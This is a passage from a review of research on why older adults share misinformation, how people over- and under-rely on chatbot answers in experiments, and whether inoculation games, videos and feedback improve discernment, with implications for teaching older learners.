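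Partisanship probably isn't the whole explanation. Guess and colleagues found that the age gap in sharing remained after they allowed for party or ideology, although those measures don't capture how strongly people feel about the other side. Lyons and colleagues showed that older people are more partisan and visit more dubious sites, but not that the partisanship causes the visits, and most of their analysis was exploratory. An age gap also appeared in the health research, though few people look up medical treatments to support their party. That gap was much smaller than the one for politics, as partisanship would predict.

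Another possibility is that older people share more false stories because they see more of them. Grinberg and colleagues set aside the most extreme accounts and found that age was one of the two strongest predictors of how much of a person's feed came from fake news sources. Once their model included exposure, age had only a small effect on whether a person shared any fake news. This is good evidence that exposure matters, but it leaves open why older people's feeds contain more fake news. Twitter users chose which accounts to follow, so taste or partisanship may have produced the exposure. In the 2018 web records, both the number of visits to dubious news sites and their share of all news visits rose with age, so reading more news isn't enough to explain the exposure either.

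Memory plays a smaller part. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have met it before, and this effect could grow with age if older people rely more on familiarity. Lyons (2023) tested this in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, using 8,730 people from the same surveys. Seeing a false headline once, about two weeks earlier, raised its rating from 2.04 to 2.09 among people under 30 and from 1.83 to 1.98 among those aged 60 and over, an increase three times as large. But older people still believed a repeated false headline less than young people believed one they were seeing for the first time. The effect of repetition at 60 and over was also only about a third as large as the effect of a headline favouring the reader's party. One earlier viewing is limited exposure, though, and people may see a popular false story many times.

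The remaining explanation is weaker digital skills. Good results on headline tests count against it, but less than they seem to, because participants are given a headline and told to judge it. They don't have to notice that something is an advertisement or decide for themselves that a story needs checking. The CU Boulder article mentions earlier research in which older adults often failed to distinguish paid advertisements from news. Headline tests also mostly reward news literacy, an understanding of how news is produced. In Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?*, Lyons says that news literacy rises with age while digital literacy falls.

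Lyons and colleagues had no measure of digital literacy, so they tested the skills explanation indirectly. If older people lack skills that younger people have, training should help them more. In the third survey, half of the 4,907 respondents read ten short tips for spotting false news, such as checking the web address and looking for other reports. The tips improved discernment by 0.13 points on average, and the benefit was almost the same for people aged 60 and over as for those under 30. However, the margin of error on that comparison is about 0.15 points either way, which is larger than the average benefit, so the tips could have helped older people considerably more than younger ones without the survey detecting it.

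Some researchers still regard skills as central. *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors* (2026) cites a survey of 6,068 adults in four countries in which older people were less likely to notice or make corrections of misinformation on social media. Missing a correction is a different failure from misjudging a headline, though the same person could do both. The *Nature Aging* research also found that people with worse discernment saw more low-credibility health videos on YouTube. Weak judgement may matter more for health content than for political content.

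### What carries over to chatbots

Sharing a political story is public, and people can do it to please friends, annoy opponents or show which side they are on, without examining whether the story is true. Asking a chatbot about two medicines is usually private, and the person asking has reason to want the right answer. The explanations for sharing therefore differ in what they predict about chatbots.

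Partisanship predicts very little about most practical questions. There is no Republican or Democratic position on ibuprofen and blood pressure, for example, and Lyons says that health misinformation does not give people the same "feeling of team identity". Partisanship could still matter when a question touches on politics, as questions about vaccines or the future of state pensions often do. A strongly partisan user might accept a wrong answer that suits their side and reject a right one that does not. That user would both over-rely and under-rely on the chatbot, and an average across topics might hide both errors.

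Greater exposure would mean that people see more wrong answers, but not that they accept each one more readily. With chatbots, older adults are less exposed, since far fewer people over 65 than under 30 use them. Chatbot users also have no feed of like-minded accounts sharing the same stories. AI summaries above search results are a partial exception because they appear unrequested.

Repetition would be expected to cause some over-reliance. If a man has heard from two neighbours that a supplement cures joint pain, and a chatbot then repeats this false claim, the answer will feel familiar, and he may take that as a sign that it is correct. The headline results suggest that this effect would be somewhat stronger in older people but still modest. However, those results come from political news, and none of the studies involved people repeating a chatbot's answer.

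Of the explanations for sharing misinformation, weaker digital skills most directly predict over-reliance on chatbots. People who do not know that a chatbot can give a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose have less reason to check it, and those who do not know how to open a linked source cannot use it to check. This explanation has the weakest support as an account of political sharing, but it may be the most relevant one for chatbots.

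Older people's good scores on headline tests also offer little reassurance about their use of chatbots. Lyons suggests that older adults tend to rely on what they already know. That helps when a headline concerns a politician they have followed for 30 years, but people often ask a chatbot because they lack the knowledge. Sultan and colleagues also found that people judged headlines better when the source was displayed (β = 0.44). Newspaper readers can learn over the years which papers to trust, but a chatbot may combine material from a hospital and a supplement seller in the same tone. Unless it names its sources, readers can't use them to help judge the answer.

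Older people's scepticism may also serve them worse with chatbots than in headline tests. Almost all the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled used equal numbers of true and false headlines. A tendency to judge things false does more harm when most answers are right, as with the imaginary Course A. But people who tend to doubt headlines may not be as sceptical of advice they have asked for.

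The closest behavioural evidence comes from people looking for health information, which is also private and practical. The health-browsing research found that most people avoided low-credibility sites altogether. Those who did visit them seldom came from Google or Facebook, and usually went directly or clicked through from other such sites. These visitors were also already more likely to believe false health claims. If one of them asked a chatbot about such a claim, the greater danger might be that they would reject a correct answer.

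Browsing records do not show whether people believed what they read. Search tasks give better evidence of this, because researchers can mark the answers people find. Alger, Rahman and Schmitter-Edgecombe (2026), in *Predictors of Accuracy on an Online Health Information Search Task*, found that age explained a significant part of the differences in older adults' accuracy. They suggest that future research should explore whether teaching people to evaluate credibility would help. Their result is a reason not to assume that people who judge headlines well are also good at finding accurate answers themselves.

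### Skills, sharing and what a course could change

Some courses for older people, including MediaWise for Seniors, teach participants to check what they read online. If the partisanship explanation is right, a participant might learn to identify a false story and still share it because it makes the other party look bad. She might also check only the stories she dislikes. Van Boven therefore advises people to look hard at what they post, how much they post and how their own partisanship affects their judgement of headlines. In *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) argues that remedies must also deal with the supply of dubious content, the demand for it and how social media works.

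It would be a mistake to redesign a chatbot course around political hostility. Such lessons might reduce the sharing of false stories, but they wouldn't help the woman with the sore knee, who needs to know what to include in her question and where to check the answer. The teacher can make more limited use of the partisanship findings by choosing practice questions without an obvious political side, because when a learner rejects a chatbot's correct answer about a politician, the teacher can't tell whether he distrusts the chatbot or dislikes the politician.

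Organisers face the same problem when they evaluate a course. Counting the false stories that learners share before and after the course would not show whether they had become better at handling chatbot answers. Visits to bad health sites would be an equally poor measure. In a class of 20 people who browsed like the adults in the health research, about 17 would have visited no such site in the four weeks before the course, so they could not improve on that measure.

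## Laboratory experiments: following right and wrong chatbot answers

In an experiment, researchers know which chatbot answers are wrong and can count how many people follow each one, which surveys and browsing records don't allow. Few of these experiments have focused on older people. The only 2026 experiment limited to people aged 60 and over did not show them any wrong answers. Two others included some participants in their 60s and 70s but did not compare them with younger participants. The rest mostly show how younger adults treat chatbots.

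### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with the option of consulting a chatbot. The puzzles were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick mistake. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People are tempted to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with accuracy without a chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

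In *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, Tangermann reports that the 359 people in one of the experiments followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but accepted most of both. Using the formulas given earlier, their discrimination (d′) was about 0.62 and their response bias (c) about −1.14, close to the imaginary learner's scores before any training. The percentages cover only the puzzles on which people used the chatbot, and people who had already solved a puzzle had little reason to use it.

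Using the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, even when it had misled them. People followed it more if they trusted AI more, had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or took less pleasure in effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave do not list age among these traits in their abstract. Fluid intelligence tends to decline in later life, so older people might follow wrong advice more often, but people over 60 judged headlines about as well as younger people did.

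### What people learn from an assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how much to trust an assistant over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

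In the first four conversations, the chatbot was right every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded who switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Did they learn the correct answers? | Switched if the chatbot had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
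|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students, mean age 22 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students, mean age 21 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 203 students, mean age 21 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | (same experiment) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 adults, from a sample with a mean age of 37 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about, and the chatbot answered correctly about half the time. The third ended with the question each student was most confident they had answered correctly, so the chatbot was always wrong.

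Students who did not learn the correct answers could not tell a good assistant from a bad one. In the second experiment, 89% of them still switched after the assistant had given four wrong answers in a row. In the third, 48% gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, though the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues had told all participants that "the advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Many still followed wrong answers, and because everyone got the warning, the experiments cannot show whether it helped.

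Feedback made a large difference to how often students accepted the chatbot's final answer. That answer was wrong in every case, so accepting it was over-reliance. Among students whose chatbot had always been wrong until then, feedback cut acceptance from 48% to 21%. Among those whose chatbot had always been right, acceptance was 67% with feedback and 38% without it. The students had learned how good the chatbot was and applied this to the next answer. This is a sensible way to treat a reliable adviser, but it doesn't protect against the adviser's occasional mistakes.

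Participants did resist some false claims on their own. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback came round to 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with but only 48% of the false ones. Yet having caught an assistant in several errors, they were no warier of it afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. Even people who did reach that conclusion often failed to act on it. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% still followed it on the last question. (About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.)

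People were better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they were more confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that people who had been 50% sure of their own answer switched 83% of the time when the chatbot was right and 82% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.04. For people who had been 90% sure, the figures were 77% and 60%, a d′ of about 0.49. Everyday use is probably closer to the 50% case, since people are seldom sure of the answer. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy, as 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

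Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Half the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, and 17% of them switched on the last question, compared with 42% of those who talked to the chatbot. In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser, a stranger who typed arguments for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Participants agreed with human advisers in 65% of conversations and with chatbots in 83%. A record of four right answers in a row made human advisers little more persuasive (51% of participants switched, against 45% with a mixed record), but it made chatbots much more persuasive. A peer educator who contradicts a chatbot from memory could face the same disadvantage, though unlike the advisers, she would know her learners. She might do better to show them a trustworthy source.

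### Using feedback in a class

A teacher might show a class ten chatbot answers about medicines and ask who would follow each one. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that she should reveal the correct answer every time, because students learned nothing about the assistant from its errors unless someone confirmed that the answers were wrong. She should also avoid a run of correct answers, which could make the class more willing to accept a wrong one next.

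The third experiment does not show that a run of wrong answers is safer. It ended with a wrong chatbot answer for everyone, so it could not measure how many right answers the newly sceptical students would have rejected. A course that used only wrong answers could produce the same result as the imaginary Course A.

A mixture of right and wrong answers is the obvious choice, but if half the practice answers are wrong, learners may conclude that half of all chatbot answers are wrong. The teacher would need to explain that she had added extra mistakes for practice and say roughly how common errors are on such questions. She could also explain how to tell that each wrong answer was wrong, which Jones and colleagues did not try. For example, she could point out that a chatbot recommended ibuprofen without asking, as a pharmacist would, about other medicines.

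Feedback also seems to help people who are deciding for themselves whether to ask a chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half the participants earned a 20-cent bonus and found out at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted more than half of it. Because these participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated. Their extra caution does not seem to have made them miss out on good advice, since Shaw and Nave report that an accurate chatbot added to the gains from the bonus and feedback.

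This kind of feedback mostly ends when the class ends. The woman with the sore knee may not find out for months whether ibuprofen has raised her blood pressure, and if it has, she may blame something else. At home, she can get quick feedback only by checking the answer herself.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants aged 19 to 78 (mean age 46) decide whether and how to check a chatbot's answers. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot offered an answer to every question and was wrong on three. Participants could question it further, click through to a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

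Checking was more a habit than a response to particular answers. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. People who trusted them more were less likely to open another source and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Asking the same chatbot is a poor check if it defends its mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, chatbots backed down in 11% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer against someone who disagreed. GPT-5, the later of the two models used, never backed down in 702 conversations. These chatbots were instructed to persuade, so an ordinary one may correct itself more readily.

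Yazan and colleagues measured "chatbot literacy" by asking people how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. Scores did not predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but people who scored higher were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and no less likely to accept its answer when it was right. A good course would aim for this pattern. People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong but not when it was right. These are correlations, however, and teaching people what AI terms mean might not give them the judgement of those who already know.

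Yazan and colleagues left age out of their analysis of checking and accuracy. Older participants had slightly lower chatbot literacy (r = −0.20), so they may have been a little worse at spotting wrong answers, but age accounts for only about 4% of the variation in literacy. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed were probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age.

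People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, which was the least expected result. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues wrote the questions so that online sources would conflict. The right answer to the plant question was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, but Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so a conscientious person could check and still get it wrong. Checking a bus timetable or the state pension age should work much better, since one official page usually gives the answer.

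People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way of checking. The evidence for their advice is weak, because individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI tools. People who ask a second chatbot may just be more accurate for other reasons.

### Explaining a chatbot's limits and looking for its faults

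A simpler approach is to tell people what a system gets wrong before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tried this in their skin lesion experiment, with participants aged 18 to 78. Everyone read an introduction to AI and the assessment tool, which makes this the closest of the experiments to a short AI-literacy lesson. One group saw no examples of the tool's assessments. Other groups saw two confident assessments, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result.

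Only the lesson on limits had a noticeable effect, and it was small and inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the tool's actual performance. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the lesson reliably changed how closely trust matched performance on three of the six measures, and how closely estimates of accuracy matched it on four. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

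Jones and colleagues' results suggest that ratings in Ventura and colleagues' experiment did not improve with practice because nobody told participants which assessments were right. Ventura and colleagues did not ask people to act on the assessments, only to rate them, so their experiment cannot show whether the lesson would have changed what anyone did. It does suggest that a good explanation at the start of a course is unlikely to be enough without practice and feedback.

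A livelier exercise would be to have learners look for the chatbot's mistakes. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for wrong, questionable or unfair responses. Across 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Their trust in the chatbot rose after the exercise, whether or not they had found any problems. Those who had trusted it most at the start were less likely to report a problem.

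Some of that increase may have been reasonable, since someone who searches hard for faults and finds none has some evidence that the chatbot is reliable, but it is harder to justify in people who did find faults. Tolsdorf and colleagues think that participants judged the chatbot by how capable and useful it seemed. They measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not whether they followed its answers, but the result should still worry anyone planning such an exercise. As chatbots improve, a class may look for mistakes, find none and leave more trusting. A teacher who wants learners to see errors should bring saved examples of them.

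### When the chatbot sounds like a friend

Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The researchers stress this result, but the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right. That second effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them said it put them off.

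A study of health workers in India found a much larger effect. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) visited 61 women in rural Rajasthan who advise families on vaccination, pregnancy and infant care. They were aged 29 to 57, so none was an older adult by the usual definitions. Each saw mock-ups of chatbot conversations and said whether she would follow the advice. The medical content was the same in every version, but the chatbot either presented itself as a neutral information service, summarized what most local health workers do, spoke as a friend with stories about fellow workers, or spoke for the health department.

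On routine questions, the women said they would follow the friend's wrong advice 90% of the time, which was 18 answers out of 20. They would follow only one of the health department's 11 wrong answers. Adding the harder questions, for which official guidance often clashes with village life, gives these totals:

| How the chatbot presented itself | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
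|---|---|---|
| Friend with stories about fellow workers | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| What most local health workers do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Neutral information service | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The numbers are small, but the difference between the chatbot that sounded like a friend and the one that sounded like a health department is far too large to be due to chance. The official style also did not make the women reject more right answers. One woman said she had given the friendly chatbot "just a quick yes" because it confirmed something she did every day. Another said the official style had made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew, which was how she noticed the mistake.

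That second explanation is a reason the result might not carry over to older people at home. These women had on average 15 years of experience and had trained on the department's own guidelines, so they could recognise a false claim about them. A retired man asking about his pension has no such training, and an official tone might make him more obedient. The friend's advice also included a claim, invented by the researchers, that a colleague had done the same thing, and it is reasonable to give weight to a colleague's experience.

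The women liked the friendly version best. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions, while the health department version won 11. Anyone choosing a chatbot by user preference would have picked the one whose mistakes users were least likely to catch. Similarly, learners on a course may enjoy a session with someone like themselves but also be less critical of what that person tells them about chatbots. However, Wadhwa and colleagues tested a chatbot that imitated a peer, and a real peer can encourage people to question what they hear.

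### Safety cues on the screen for people over 60

If tone can change how carefully people read an answer, other features of the screen might too. Changing these features would have a practical advantage over teaching, because a message built into a chatbot also reaches people who would never come to a class.

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 200 adults aged 60 and over in mainland China. Their average age was about 68, and about 40% had used an AI chatbot before. A third needed help from a relative or an interviewer to complete the survey, so the sample included people whom most online experiments miss. Each person saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw versions with source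 labels and a short message warning that the answer might be incomplete and recommending that they check authoritative sources or ask a professional.

| | Ordinary screen | Screen with safety cues |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check the answer (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Trustworthiness of the chatbot (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Calibration index (higher means more risk of over-reliance) | 0.29 | −0.29 |
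| Opened optional source information | 27% | 42% |

The cues raised people's intention to check by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) without making the answers harder to understand. The effect was about the same for people with weak and strong digital skills. The difference in intention to rely on the answer was too small to distinguish from chance. More people opened the optional source information when they had seen the cues, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for differences between the two groups.

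Yu and colleagues calculated the calibration index by subtracting each person's intention to check from their intention to rely, after putting both on the same scale. About four-fifths of the improvement in the index comes from the rise in intention to check. The index doesn't measure calibration as defined earlier, and it takes no account of whether an answer was right. Every answer in the experiment was cautious and correct.

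People who say they will check an answer may not do so, and the cues gave participants little to check with, because the source labels had names such as "authoritative source A" and did not correspond to real documents. Yu and colleagues chose these labels to avoid implying that anyone had verified the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a reminder can make older people more willing to check an answer, but gives no evidence that they would catch a wrong one. To test that, researchers would have to include some wrong answers and give participants real sources to open. They could then compare the cues with a lesson in how to use those sources.

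## Prebunking and inoculation experiments

Yu and colleagues put their safety message on the same screen as the chatbot's answer. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they encounter it. The most studied kind is inoculation, which adds a weakened example and a refutation to the warning. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in inoculation experiments, nearly all of which used headlines or social media posts. Inoculated people usually trust false posts less, but researchers disagree about whether they have become better at telling true from false or only more suspicious. The difference matters a great deal for chatbots because most of their answers are right.

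### From toothbrushing to fake news

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. He studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth after meals. People hold these beliefs firmly but have never had to defend them, so a single opposing essay could shake them. Reading a mild attack on a belief, followed by a refutation, protected people better than reading more arguments in favour of it, which gave little protection.

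A modern inoculation follows the same steps. Suppose a teacher wants to protect her class against the false claim that a supplement cures joint pain. She first warns them that sellers will try to persuade them, so that they want to defend themselves. She then shows them a weak version of the sales pitch, in which a neighbour takes the supplement and her knees stop hurting. Next, she refutes it by explaining that joint pain comes and goes, so one person's recovery proves little. Finally, the class practises on new examples. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives a template for the warning and refutation: "people may try to manipulate you by saying X", followed by "this is not true, because Y".

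In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) count a treatment as true inoculation only if it contains a weakened example. A warning by itself is prebunking but not inoculation.

The teacher's lesson is issue-based if it deals only with this supplement, and technique-based if it teaches the class to distrust personal testimonials in general. She has to know the false claim in advance to teach an issue-based lesson, but a technique-based lesson could protect people against claims that nobody has made yet, which is why most recent games and videos are technique-based. Some evidence suggests that protection spreads. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which people also resisted arguments that their inoculation had not covered.

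### Games and short videos

Bad News is a free online game, lasting about 15 minutes, in which players run a fake news business and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, dividing groups, inventing conspiracies, discrediting opponents and trolling. The theory is that people who have used a trick will recognise it later.

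Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, report that the game lowered trust in false posts by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52) in the original study of players who had chosen to answer a survey. In their own randomised experiment, the effect was d = 0.60. But the result can depend heavily on which posts researchers use. Among 968 players in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the game lowered trust in one set of false posts by d = 0.20 but made no significant difference to trust in another.

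Videos are easier to show in a class and take less time. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five videos they had made, each about 90 seconds long and covering one manipulation technique. About a thousand US adults took part in each test, and half of them watched an unrelated video instead. Participants then rated ten invented posts, some of which used the technique while others covered the same topic neutrally.

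| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique (d) | Telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| False choice between two options | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Every video improved recognition of the technique more than it improved judgements of trustworthiness. The scapegoating video's effect on trustworthiness could have been due to chance.

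Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, some viewers saw a single headline and had to name the technique it used. The researchers compared 11,432 of their answers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the advertisements. The gap between the two groups' percentages of correct answers was h = 0.09, or at most four or five percentage points, just below the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. It is impressive that an advertisement had any measurable effect up to a day later, but the test measured only whether people could name a technique they had just learned about.

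### How old the participants were

None of these experiments was limited to older adults. The evidence for this age group is stronger for the videos, because Roozenbeek and colleagues matched their samples to the US population and found no consistent difference in benefit by age. However, a thousand people per video is too few to rule out a moderate difference at age 70.

The oldest sample comes from a later experiment on the emotional-language video, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025). The median age of the 2,220 people who completed the experiment was 55, so about half were older adults by the lowest thresholds used in this research. The video had a modest effect on the group as a whole. These people stayed in the study for a month, while 60% of participants dropped out,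 which suggests they were unusually patient with online surveys.

There is almost no evidence on how the games work for older adults. More than half of the 968 Bad News players mentioned above were under 30, and in one of Leder and colleagues' experiments only about five of 191 participants were over 50. A game that asks players to build a following on a simulated Twitter might also confuse people who have never used Twitter.

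### Better judges or more suspicious ones?

A game that lowers trust in false posts may have taught players to spot them, or it may have made players distrust posts in general. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) tested which by reanalysing five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true posts but left them out of their main analysis.

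Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true post above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their measure of bias runs from −1 (believing everything) to 1 (believing nothing). They used these measures instead of d′ and c, which rest on stricter assumptions.

| Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
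|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, online players (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, randomised (2020) | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris or no game, same experiment | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, first experiment (2021) | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Bad News, second experiment (2021) | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, online players (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

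Every group that played an inoculation game became clearly more suspicious, but their ability to tell true information from false barely changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could make the games harmful, since disbelieving the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. Someone who wrongly rejects the evidence for a vaccine may fall seriously ill, whereas someone who believes that phone masts spread COVID-19 may not act on that belief. A person who rejects a chatbot's correct advice to see a pharmacist makes the same kind of mistake as the person who rejects the vaccine evidence.

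The games may still teach players something, despite the results in the table. Groups of 54 or 58 people are too small to reveal a modest gain, and the two 2021 experiments used only three true posts alongside 18 false ones. In the largest group, discrimination improved slightly (d = 0.17), but those players judged only two true posts and three false ones.

Later experiments with more true posts have mostly supported the objection. In *Mixed news about the Bad News Game*, four teams repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment, and all found that the game reduced belief in true posts as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones.

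Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. The psychologist Tom Stafford calls this a clear signal but not a decisive one because, as he points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*, all 33 experiments came from the supporters' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments does not remove it.

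The two sides may also be measuring different skills. In the video experiments, a "manipulative" post used a manipulation technique but was not necessarily false, so participants could score well without judging whether anything was true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants identify it, but helped them tell true posts from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

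In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, some participants also became worse at recognising harmless posts as harmless, perhaps because they too freely applied the names of techniques they had just learned. These effects were usually small.

People scrolling at home must also notice a technique without being asked to look for it. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, gave 2,430 people in the UK a simulated social media feed and found that inoculation reduced their engagement with misinformation more than "false" tags did. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a feed and found "limited effectiveness", as their title says. The evidence that inoculation changes what people do unprompted is therefore mixed.

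### Feedback and the skill of recognising true posts

Leder and colleagues, who include several leading supporters of inoculation, tried to address the objection. In their first experiment, all participants played Bad News and then rated 12 posts. Half of them learned after each rating whether the post was real or fake and which technique, if any, it used. A week later, those who had received feedback trusted false posts less than the others did (by 0.56 standard deviations) and true posts more (by 1.03). The final test used different posts from the ones on which they had received feedback, so they had not simply memorized the answers.

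A second experiment, with just over 300 UK residents aged 40 on average, compared kinds of feedback. Telling players only whether they were right lowered their trust in false posts by 0.35 standard deviations and raised their trust in true ones by 0.47. Asking players to name the technique as well gave no extra benefit, and their trust in false posts did not fall reliably more than that of players who got no feedback. This is encouraging for a course on chatbots, because a teacher can say whether a chatbot's answer was right even when it contains no technique to name.

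Leder and colleagues also added feedback to the public versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Players who wrongly called a real headline misleading were told that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". Without feedback, both games lowered trust in real news, but with it, players became better at telling real posts from misleading ones, mainly because they recognised more of the real ones. The researchers switched the feedback on and off at different times instead of randomly assigning players to receive it.

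Everyone in these experiments played a game, so the experiments can't isolate the game's effect. Feedback alone might have worked just as well, which would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that people learned how reliable a chatbot was only when someone told them the correct answers. A teacher with an hour would do better to spend it on practice with feedback than on playing Bad News.

### How quickly the effects fade

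The game Bad News apparently reduces trust in false posts for months only when players are tested repeatedly. In a 2021 experiment by Maertens and others, players still trusted false posts less after 13 weeks, and researchers at first thought the game might protect people for months. However, those players had also taken tests right after the game, one week later and five weeks later. In a second experiment, players took one test straight away and the next after nine weeks, by which time the effect had become negligible. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, the tests had preserved players' suspicion of posts in general, since players had not become better at telling true posts from false ones in either experiment.

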